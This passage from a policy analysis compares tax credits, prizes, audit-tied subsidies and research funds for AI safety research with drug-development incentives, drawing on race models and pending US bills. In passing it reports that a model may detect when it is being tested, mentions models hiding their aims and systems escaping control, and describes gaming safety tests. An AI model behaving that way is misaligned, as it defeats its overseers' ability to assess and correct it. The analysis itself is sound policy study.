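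The second rule costs much less, but it gives little incentive to add spending, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. Suppose Matrix's spending is growing steadily, and it considers adding a one-time $1 million project. The project would earn an extra $250,000 of credit this year, but it would also raise next year's baseline by $1 million and so reduce next year's credit by $250,000. At a discount rate of 10 percent, getting the money a year early is worth only about $23,000, or 2.3 percent of the project's cost.

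A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the years before the credit began, would avoid this problem. But it would need adjusting as the industry grew, and new companies would have no earlier spending to measure against.

Another approach is the existing US research credit, which companies can claim at either 20 percent or 14 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). The 14 percent credit applies to spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years. If Matrix had spent $39 million in each of those years and all its research qualified, its $40 million would earn a credit of about $2.9 million. ARI says its credit would complement existing research incentives, so a bill would also have to specify whether a company could claim both credits for the same dollar.

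### Subsidies for companies that pass an audit

A government could also subsidize everything a company spends if the company does enough safety research. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* compares this idea with a subsidy for safety spending alone. An outside auditor would examine a company's spending plans and certify those that met a minimum safety requirement.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $1 billion, including $40 million on safety. A 1 percent subsidy on its whole budget would be worth about $10 million, the same as a 25 percent credit on its safety spending. If the auditor required $45 million of safety spending, the developer would spend another $5 million to collect the $10 million. If the auditor required $60 million, the developer would have to spend another $20 million and would probably decline. Once it met the requirement, it would have hardly any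 further incentive to spend on safety.

The paper finds that both kinds of subsidy promote safety better than cheap, unrestricted computing power, which companies can also use to build more powerful systems. Another theoretical study, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), finds that subsidizing developers who are only slightly more careful than their competitors doesn't reliably improve safety. Both results come from mathematical models of how companies behave, so they depend on the models' assumptions.

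### Paying for safety milestones

In December 2024, the German economic research institute ZEW proposed a pull incentive for the European Union in *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024). The paper recommends a series of milestones for safe generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound). The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a reward announced in advance, and the others could compete for the next one. The plan cites the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines as a precedent.

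A milestone might require a system to make fewer factual errors when the user asks for accuracy. Companies could choose their own methods, and universities could compete too. The EU could require entrants to be based in Europe or to release their systems openly.

Each milestone would require a system to be useful as well as safe, because a system could avoid giving dangerous answers by never answering. The plan suggests measuring usefulness with public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where people judge two systems' answers without knowing which system wrote which. To test safety, it relies on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

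Rehse and his co-authors recognize that companies might learn to pass the test without making their systems safer. If the test looked for forbidden words, for example, a developer could train its system to avoid those words and still produce harmful text. They expect a varied group of testers to be harder to fool than any single test. That is reasonable, but a milestone can reward only safety that testers know how to measure.

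Paying only the first to succeed also means the reward must be larger than the cost of the work. Suppose three equally capable developers each spend €20 million trying to reach a milestone, and one of the three is certain to win. Each has a one-in-three chance, so the reward must be at least €60 million for them to break even on average. The EU would be paying for several attempts, which is useful if nobody knows which method will work, but wasteful if the developers all try the same one.

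### How ZEW would set the size of the reward

The EU would not know what reward each developer needed, and developers, like drug companies, would have a reason to exaggerate it. ZEW's plan uses a method called choice matching to encourage honest answers. Developers would first register for the competition, and the EU would survey a random sample of them. It would ask each developer for the smallest reward that would persuade it to compete to reach the milestone first. It would also ask how much the developer would pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI systems.

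The EU would then offer each developer GPUs at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Ideally, it would require the purchase. The method assumes that developers with more expensive plans also value GPUs more. A developer with a cheap plan that claimed to need a large reward would have to buy GPUs at a price it considered too high.

Suppose a developer needs €40 million and values a GPU at €25,000, but claims to need €100 million. Developers that really need that much value a GPU at €35,000. If the developer has to buy 100 GPUs at €35,000 each, it overpays by €1 million.

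That penalty may be too small. If the false answer raised the reward by €15 million, a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning would expect to gain €5 million. One answer would hardly affect the reward in a survey of hundreds of companies, but according to the plan, fewer than a handful of EU companies compete internationally in generative AI. Rehse and his co-authors acknowledge that participants might collude to push rewards up, but they think imprecise information is better than none and would set rewards on the high side when in doubt.

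The plan doesn't propose a total budget. The EU would decide how much to offer after seeing the survey answers, which could also help set the reward for each later milestone.

### Prizes, contracts and medals

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests much larger prizes, of millions or even billions of dollars, for major safety breakthroughs in fields such as interpretability. The aim is to make progress on safety as lucrative as progress on more powerful systems. Such prizes could attract people whom no grant committee would have chosen. As with other pull incentives, researchers would first have to finance the work, and the funder would have to define a breakthrough in advance.

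The same paper proposes that leading AI companies agree to spend a share of their profits or research hours on safety. This would cost the public nothing, but a company can break a voluntary promise. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. Arbel reports that the team received 1 to 2 percent.

Arbel also suggests rewarding companies through government purchasing. Developers that showed leadership on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. For inventions that others can easily copy, he proposes patents with compulsory licensing. A company that discovered a better safety technique would have to license it to competitors for a modest royalty, which would give the company some return on research it might otherwise have kept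 secret or never begun.

His cheapest proposal is a presidential medal for about three organizations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods or tools. He compares it with the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, a US government award for well-run organizations with no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by NIST, which runs the Baldrige award, estimated that the award's benefits were about 820 times its cost. Even if the estimate is right, most of those benefits came from improvements to companies' own operations, which they had a commercial reason to make.

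### Funds for independent research

A fund can pay researchers who owe no tax and have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The fund offers grants of up to £1 million for alignment research.

The Alignment Project is push funding, like the grants that product development partnerships receive. A research fund chooses among proposals and pays for the work, but unlike those partnerships, it doesn't manage projects until the results are in use. AI companies may still have to adopt the results before any system becomes safer.

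The £15 million is about $20 million at $1.30 to the pound. A 25 percent credit would pay out that much on $80 million of company research. The companies would choose the projects, and the government would pay for some that they were planning anyway. With a fund, officials and their advisers choose the projects, and they can reject work that a company would probably pay for itself. But a fund can't easily give outside researchers the access to unreleased AI systems that a company's own staff have.

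Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan would also support independent research with money recaptured from unsafe developers. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft would have used some of the penalty revenue to develop better safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks could help the IRS decide which research deserved the credit, but the credit would have to start without them.

### Which designs have become law

ARI tried to get its credit into the large tax and spending package that Congress was preparing in 2025. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation, so they might accept a financial incentive more readily. Congress passed the package that July without the credit.

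Members of Congress have proposed other tax credits connected with AI. The AI Workforce Training Act, introduced in February 2026, would give businesses a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend training employees in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026). American Action Forum, a think tank, describes another proposal with a 50 percent credit for training employees in cybersecurity. Neither credit would cover AI safety research.

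Prizes have made slightly more progress. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill from February 2026 that includes prize competitions, but these aim largely at bringing useful AI to market and differ greatly from a billion-dollar reward for a safety breakthrough.

Congress has been more interested in government testing and rules for developers. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would support public work on AI security but would not subsidize research at AI companies.

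The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most capable systems to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the act and several other safety bills under discussion in mid-September, including one that would require companies to be able to shut down their advanced systems. The bills it describes rely on requirements, restrictions or guidelines, and none would pay companies for safety research.

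The House had not voted on any of the main AI bills by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Jay Obernolte, the Frontier Act's sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and said the House might vote on a combined AI package in December. Of the designs for funding safety research described here, only the Alignment Project was already offering money.

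## Where AI safety research differs from drug development

Drug incentives rely on conditions that Congress could take for granted. The FDA reviews every drug before its maker can sell it, doctors can count the patients who have a disease, and a company with an approved drug has a product of its own to sell. Many drug projects mainly lack money, finishing one early endangers nobody, and development is slow enough that Congress has time to fix a badly written law. AI safety research lacks most of these advantages, although some parts of it, such as running tests, are easier.

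### Who checks the result

A company earns a priority review voucher or orphan exclusivity only if the FDA approves its drug, and the agency can refuse, as it did when Achaogen wanted to sell plazomicin for CRE infections. The orphan tax credit pays out earlier, but a company that claims it still has to satisfy the FDA before selling the drug, so it has a good reason to run proper trials.

No American regulator has to approve an AI system before its release. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent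 committee of its board oversee the results.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there were any agreed standards to check against.

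The accord would be a weak basis for a subsidy because it is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If a tax credit depended on passing the audit, each company would also be choosing an auditor whose approval could be worth millions of dollars to it. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA too, but they can't choose a different regulator. A government could avoid this problem by assigning the auditors.

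European regulators have stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, they can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them and fine their developers. But developers don't need regulators' approval before releasing a model, so even Europe has no equivalent of a drug approval that could trigger a reward.

### Tests are cheaper but easier to fool

A late-stage drug trial can need thousands of patients and take several years. Someone testing an AI system can run it thousands of times in a few days, with and without a new safety method, and nobody gets hurt if the method fails.

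Suppose a system does something harmful in 2 percent of runs, and a new method cuts that to 1 percent. With 10,000 runs of each version, a tester would expect about 200 harmful results without the method and 100 with it, a difference much too large to be chance. In a drug trial with 300 patients in each group, the same rates would produce about six bad outcomes and three, which could easily be chance. A funder of AI safety research could therefore pay for a measured improvement after asking a second team to repeat the test, which drug regulators can rarely afford to do.

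Repeating a test removes chance errors, but it doesn't help if the system behaves differently when tested. Being in a trial doesn't make bacteria respond better to an antibiotic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that a model may detect when it is being tested, and calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the prospectus, some abilities may become apparent only after release.

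Cheap tests are therefore most useful for harms that are common enough to observe and that occur whether or not the system detects the test. They are much less useful for loss of control, which may never have happened in any test and which nobody can safely provoke at full scale. A reward for test results would draw research towards the harms that are easier to test, although loss of control is a large part of the case for a subsidy.

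### Telling safety research from other research

Congress made the Orphan Drug Act workable in 1984 by letting drugs qualify based on the number of patients with a disease instead of a forecast of profits. Companies still found ways around the threshold, but they and regulators could at least look up how many people had a disease such as Parkinson's. Eligibility for an AI safety credit would have to depend on the purpose of the research, and a single project often has more than one purpose.

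Measurements of safety and capability also overlap. Arbel acknowledges that studies have found scores on many safety tests to correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities. On a test that counts false answers, for example, a model that knows more will make fewer mistakes, so a developer could improve its safety score just by training a larger model.

A funder could try to subtract the gains that come from general ability. Suppose a developer's safety score rises from 60 to 75 with a new model, and other models' scores suggest that a model that capable would normally score 72. Only three of the 15 points would then count as progress on safety. This would remove the most obvious way to collect the money, which is to build a more capable model, but the expected score is an estimate. If it could be wrong by four points in either direction, the funder couldn't tell whether safety had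 improved more than general ability would predict.

The research can still be useful despite the correlation with ability, because a system that gives fewer false answers is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But developers already have strong reasons to make their systems more capable, so a subsidy for that kind of safety would mostly pay for work they would do anyway.

Counting money or computing power (compute) is easier than using test scores, up to a point. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that compute is easy to detect and measure, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, which aims to make systems more powerful, because both can use the same chips and similar methods, and genuine safety research can make a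 system more capable. The paper also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, products and customers.

Published figures depend on what a company chooses to count. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that safety received 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share was 12 percent in the part of that research driven by AI systems. The 6 percent figure means Anthropic used about 16 times as much compute on its other AI research as on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the ratio at tens to hundreds across the industry. One week at one company can't establish the industry-wide ratio, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on safety research.

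Under a tax credit, the definition of safety research would be worth a lot of money. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on research compute and classed 6 percent of it as safety, a 25 percent credit would pay $150 million. If the developer classed 8 percent as safety, it would receive $200 million for the same research.

### Whether relabeling would be irrational

Arbel answers this concern by arguing that developers already have enough incentive to improve capabilities. He thinks it would be economically irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially since doing so could damage their reputations.

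He is probably right about redirecting money. A developer that wants to spend another $50 million on a more powerful model can find the money without deceiving the tax authorities. But relabeling doesn't redirect money, because the research stays the same.

Suppose a developer relabels $200 million of planned spending as safety research. A 25 percent subsidy would give it $50 million, and the paperwork and advisers might cost $2 million. That is a very good return, even if $50 million is small compared with the company's revenue. Large companies employ tax departments to find savings of this kind.

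Concern for its reputation would deter a developer from lying about its work more than from describing it generously. A developer that claimed a safety research credit for building a data center would look foolish if somebody found out. But it could honestly defend claiming the credit for making a model follow instructions more reliably, because that work does bear on safety.

Yin's estimates of relabeling among orphan drugs ranged from about 5 percent to at least 10 percent of the research response, under a rule with a fixed patient threshold. The share could easily be higher for an AI safety credit, because the boundary of AI safety research is vaguer, but nobody can measure it until such a credit exists.

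The credit could also favor safety research that is close to being profitable without it. Each of the three projects in the table costs $20 million and qualifies for a 25 percent credit, which reduces its cost to $15 million.

| Project | Value to the company | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in a best-selling product | $30m | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| More reliable instruction-following | $17m | Doesn't go ahead | Goes ahead |
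| Detecting whether a model hides its aims | $5m | Doesn't go ahead | Doesn't go ahead |

The company describes all three projects accurately. The credit pays $5 million for the first, which the company would have done anyway, and leads it to do the second, which also improves the product. The credit has no effect on the third, which would need a credit of 75 percent. Orphan drugs followed a similar pattern, with the lasting increase in trials occurring among the more common rare diseases.

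Paying a higher rate for a short list of problems would help with this. A public agency could also specify the studies it wanted, as the FDA does in its written requests for pediatric research. The agency would need staff who understood the research well enough to request the right studies, and it would have to revise the list as AI systems changed.

### Getting other developers to use the results

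An approved drug helps patients even if only one company makes it. But an accident at one AI company can harm everybody, so a safety method fully protects the public only if every developer of a dangerous system uses it.

The race model in Gan's paper can be used to show how much this matters. It adds up the danger from all developers over a period of rapid progress into a single number, the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is then

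*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

In Gan's main scenario, which uses illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent, and three developers contribute equally. Suppose one of them discovers a method that halves its contribution. If it keeps the method to itself, *H* falls by a sixth and the probability drops to about 68 percent. If all three use it, *H* falls by half and the probability drops to 50 percent.

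Exclusivity would therefore be a poor reward for a safety method. Orphan exclusivity keeps cheaper copies of a drug off the market for seven years, but patients can still get the original. If one developer held exclusive rights to a safety method for that long, other developers' systems would be more dangerous the whole time. Arbel's proposal for compulsory licensing avoids the worst of this harm, although even a modest royalty gives a rival some reason to do without the method.

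A free method may also spread slowly. Arbel gives the example of Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. By his account, US law didn't require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Ford had offered belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained little from it. Arbel tells the story to show that safety can be good business, as it was for Volvo, but it also shows that other companies may not copy a lifesaving invention until they are required to.

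Unlike carmakers, AI developers can add a new method to a system they have already sold by updating the software. Copying a method costs almost nothing once it is public. But some methods use extra compute or slow the system down every time somebody uses it. A subsidy for discovering such a method wouldn't pay rivals to run it.

The closest drug example is plazomicin, which reached the market with the help of public grants but hardly sold because hospitals had cheaper options. A subsidy for AI safety research could likewise produce methods that few developers use, unless it also rewarded use, as Arbel's credit for buyers of certified systems would, or the law required developers to adopt methods that worked.

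### What rich developers are short of

Arbel's other main argument is that a tax credit would influence even companies that already have plenty of money. He says the orphan drug credit solved a problem of allocation rather than financing, by changing where drug companies spent their next dollar. A safety credit would likewise influence how a research director assigns the next team of engineers or group of chips.

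Leading AI companies aren't short of cash. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would take Anthropic about an hour and 20 minutes to bring in $10 million, the amount of the credit in Haykel's Matrix example.

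This comparison doesn't refute Arbel, because a rich company still prefers a project that costs 75 cents on the dollar to an equally good one at full price. The credit's influence depends on how large it is relative to the project and whether money is the main thing the project requires.

A lab that does safety research may give up less in money than in other work that the same people and chips could do. OpenAI, for example, gave its safety team only a small fraction of the compute it had publicly promised. Arbel takes this as evidence that the problem is allocation. That seems right, but OpenAI's decision to break its promise suggests that the other uses of the compute were worth a lot to it.

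Suppose a developer expects $1 of compute to return $1.50 if it trains a better model and 80 cents if it is used for safety research. A 25 percent credit raises the return on safety research to $1.05, but the developer still trains the model because that returns more. The credit would have to be 70 percent to make the two equal. In a paper on compute, Gan quotes Anthropic as stating that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A company that can't get all the chips it wants has to take chips from other uses to give them to safety research.

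By contrast, if the orphan credit makes a trial worthwhile, a drug company can usually hire another contractor to run it and keep its other trials going.

Researchers may also be scarce. Anthropic's prospectus lists them, along with compute and money, among the resources that safety and model development compete for. If developers are already trying to hire everyone who can do the work, a 25 percent credit lets them raise a $1 million salary to $1.33 million at no extra cost. Researchers would earn more for the same amount of research, at least until the higher pay attracted new people. Grants to train researchers, or to give university teams access to compute, would address the shortage more directly.

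Some developers may also owe little tax for a credit to reduce. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has had a net loss every year since its founding in 2021, including $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that $80.7 billion is an accounting adjustment, and the operating loss was $693 million. Losses in published accounts also differ from losses for tax purposes, so these figures don't show how much tax Anthropic owes. But companies can generally deduct earlier tax losses from later profits, so a young developer may owe little tax for some time after it becomes profitable.

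Google and Meta have been profitable for years and could use a tax credit immediately. An ordinary credit would therefore give them a small advantage over newer rivals, unless Congress adopted Haykel's suggestion of cash payments or credits that companies can sell.

### What happens when developers are racing

Finishing a drug project sooner usually helps patients, but faster AI development may increase the danger to everyone, so it matters whether a subsidy also speeds up development. The evidence on this comes from mathematical models of competing companies, which help clarify the argument but can't show how large the effects would be.

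*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down.

In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. With only a few, winning is worth enough that extra resources can improve safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' university. Above a certain number, each company keeps racing because the others are, even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Extra resources then increase the risk.

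A safety credit for research that a company would have done anyway is just extra cash, which the company can spend on anything, including developing AI faster. The more research companies relabel to claim the credit, the more the credit resembles the untied resources in the model. Another $50 million wouldn't make a company with more than $100 billion in cash move much faster, but it might speed up a smaller developer.

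*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines cheaper compute, which a developer can also use for either purpose. In simplified notation, a developer uses compute *X* for performance *p* and compute *Y* for safety *s*, where *s* measures its odds of avoiding a disaster:

*p* = *B* × *X*^β and *s* = *A* × *Y*^α ÷ *p*^θ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how much extra compute helps, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ).

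Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, doubling all compute raises *s* by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, it lowers *s* by 16 percent, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for the system's greater power. So cheaper compute helps only if safety doesn't get too much harder as systems improve, and nobody knows whether that will be true of future systems.

Doubling only the safety compute would raise *s* by 41 percent, whatever the value of θ. That is a good argument for subsidizing safety alone, but only if the government can tell safety compute from other compute. The calculation leaves out any change in how hard the developers race.

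*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also includes an extreme case in which a subsidy reliably makes disaster unlikely. If one developer gets such a large subsidy that the others can't compete, it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer cares only about winning, not about how soon or how powerfully it wins. A government would also have to pick the winner, which is a much bigger decision than creating a tax credit.

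Gan's race model gives the best indication of what a successful safety subsidy might do. Three developers divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. All three would lose everything if a catastrophe happened at any of them, but finishing sooner improves a developer's chance of leading the market. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and gets the whole benefit of being ahead, so it accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the danger by about 33 times as much as the three would require if they set a common pace.

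The table shows what happens in Gan's main scenario if all three developers put more of their compute into safety.

| Share of compute for safety | Share for capability research | Risk of catastrophe while racing | Risk at the best common pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research lowers the risk, but it also makes the developers race faster. When there is less danger to avoid, a month of delay prevents less harm, so they are less willing to wait. Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the developers kept their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

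On these numbers, a subsidy that actually increased safety research would still be worth having, though it would do much less than an agreement on speed. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The 75 percent starting risk is one forecasting group's judgment, and lowering it to 25 percent shrinks the gap between racing and a common pace from 69 percentage points to 21. The common pace in the main scenario is also extremely slow, with 0.06 percent of compute going to capability research.

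By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which faster progress on safety makes it somewhat easier, or at least no harder, for companies to hold back together instead of racing. One plausible reason is that companies don't have to wait as long for safety research to catch up. If this effect on cooperation is strong enough, a subsidy could lower the risk by more than the safety research does directly.

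The conditions attached to a subsidy may also affect the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did. When a company learns very late that its rival has stopped, both may keep going forever. When it learns quickly, both eventually stop, and how far they overshoot depends on the delay. Tax returns would not help, because they are filed months after the end of the year and normally kept confidential. A tax credit that required prompt public reports on how developers were using their compute might do more, although faster news can also tempt a company to wait for the other to stop first.

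Governments can also support safety without giving money to the companies in the race. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could lower the risk and encourage private companies to be more careful. Such a project would resemble the nonprofit partnerships in drug development, but it would need a far larger budget because it would have to be a serious competitor to have that effect.

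### How long there is to get it right

Congress fixed the orphan drug definition within about a year, but most other corrections took much longer. For ten years, companies could earn tropical disease vouchers with old studies, until Congress closed that loophole. The FDA's rule against artificially subdividing common diseases took its present form 30 years after the Orphan Drug Act. These delays wasted money, but patients and drug companies still existed when the corrections came.

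AI developers may not give governments that long. Gan's main scenario runs from AI systems that can automate programming for AI research to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A company that did safety research in the first year might not file a tax return for it until the period was nearly over.

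Forecasts of how long this period will last vary widely. Those Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A subsidy should therefore do some good if progress is very fast, without becoming a permanent waste of money if it isn't.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI systems to speed up its own research could improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and apply matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The company also tells investors that it needs frequent, overlapping releases to stay competitive. Each release may change what safety researchers need to study.

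Safety research done early is worth more because it protects every later system. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts all later danger by nearly two-thirds. This favors grants that pay researchers at the start over credits that arrive after the tax year or prizes awarded after success. A prize can still work if researchers can finish within a few months, since they wouldn't have to finance the work for long.

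Short timelines could also make a subsidy worthwhile even if it mainly speeds up work already under way. Drug incentives often had the most effect on projects that were nearly finished, which was disappointing if the aim was to start new ones. But if a subsidy makes a safety method ready in six months instead of a year, the extra six months of protection could matter a great deal.

Faster research would also make the subsidy easier to evaluate and change. Drug companies need to know that a reward will still exist in nine or ten years, so Congress can't revise one often without discouraging new projects. An AI safety project that takes six months needs no such guarantee. A credit could therefore expire after two or three years instead of the ten that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. Developers would still have time to respond, and Congress could review what they had done with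 the money before renewing the credit.
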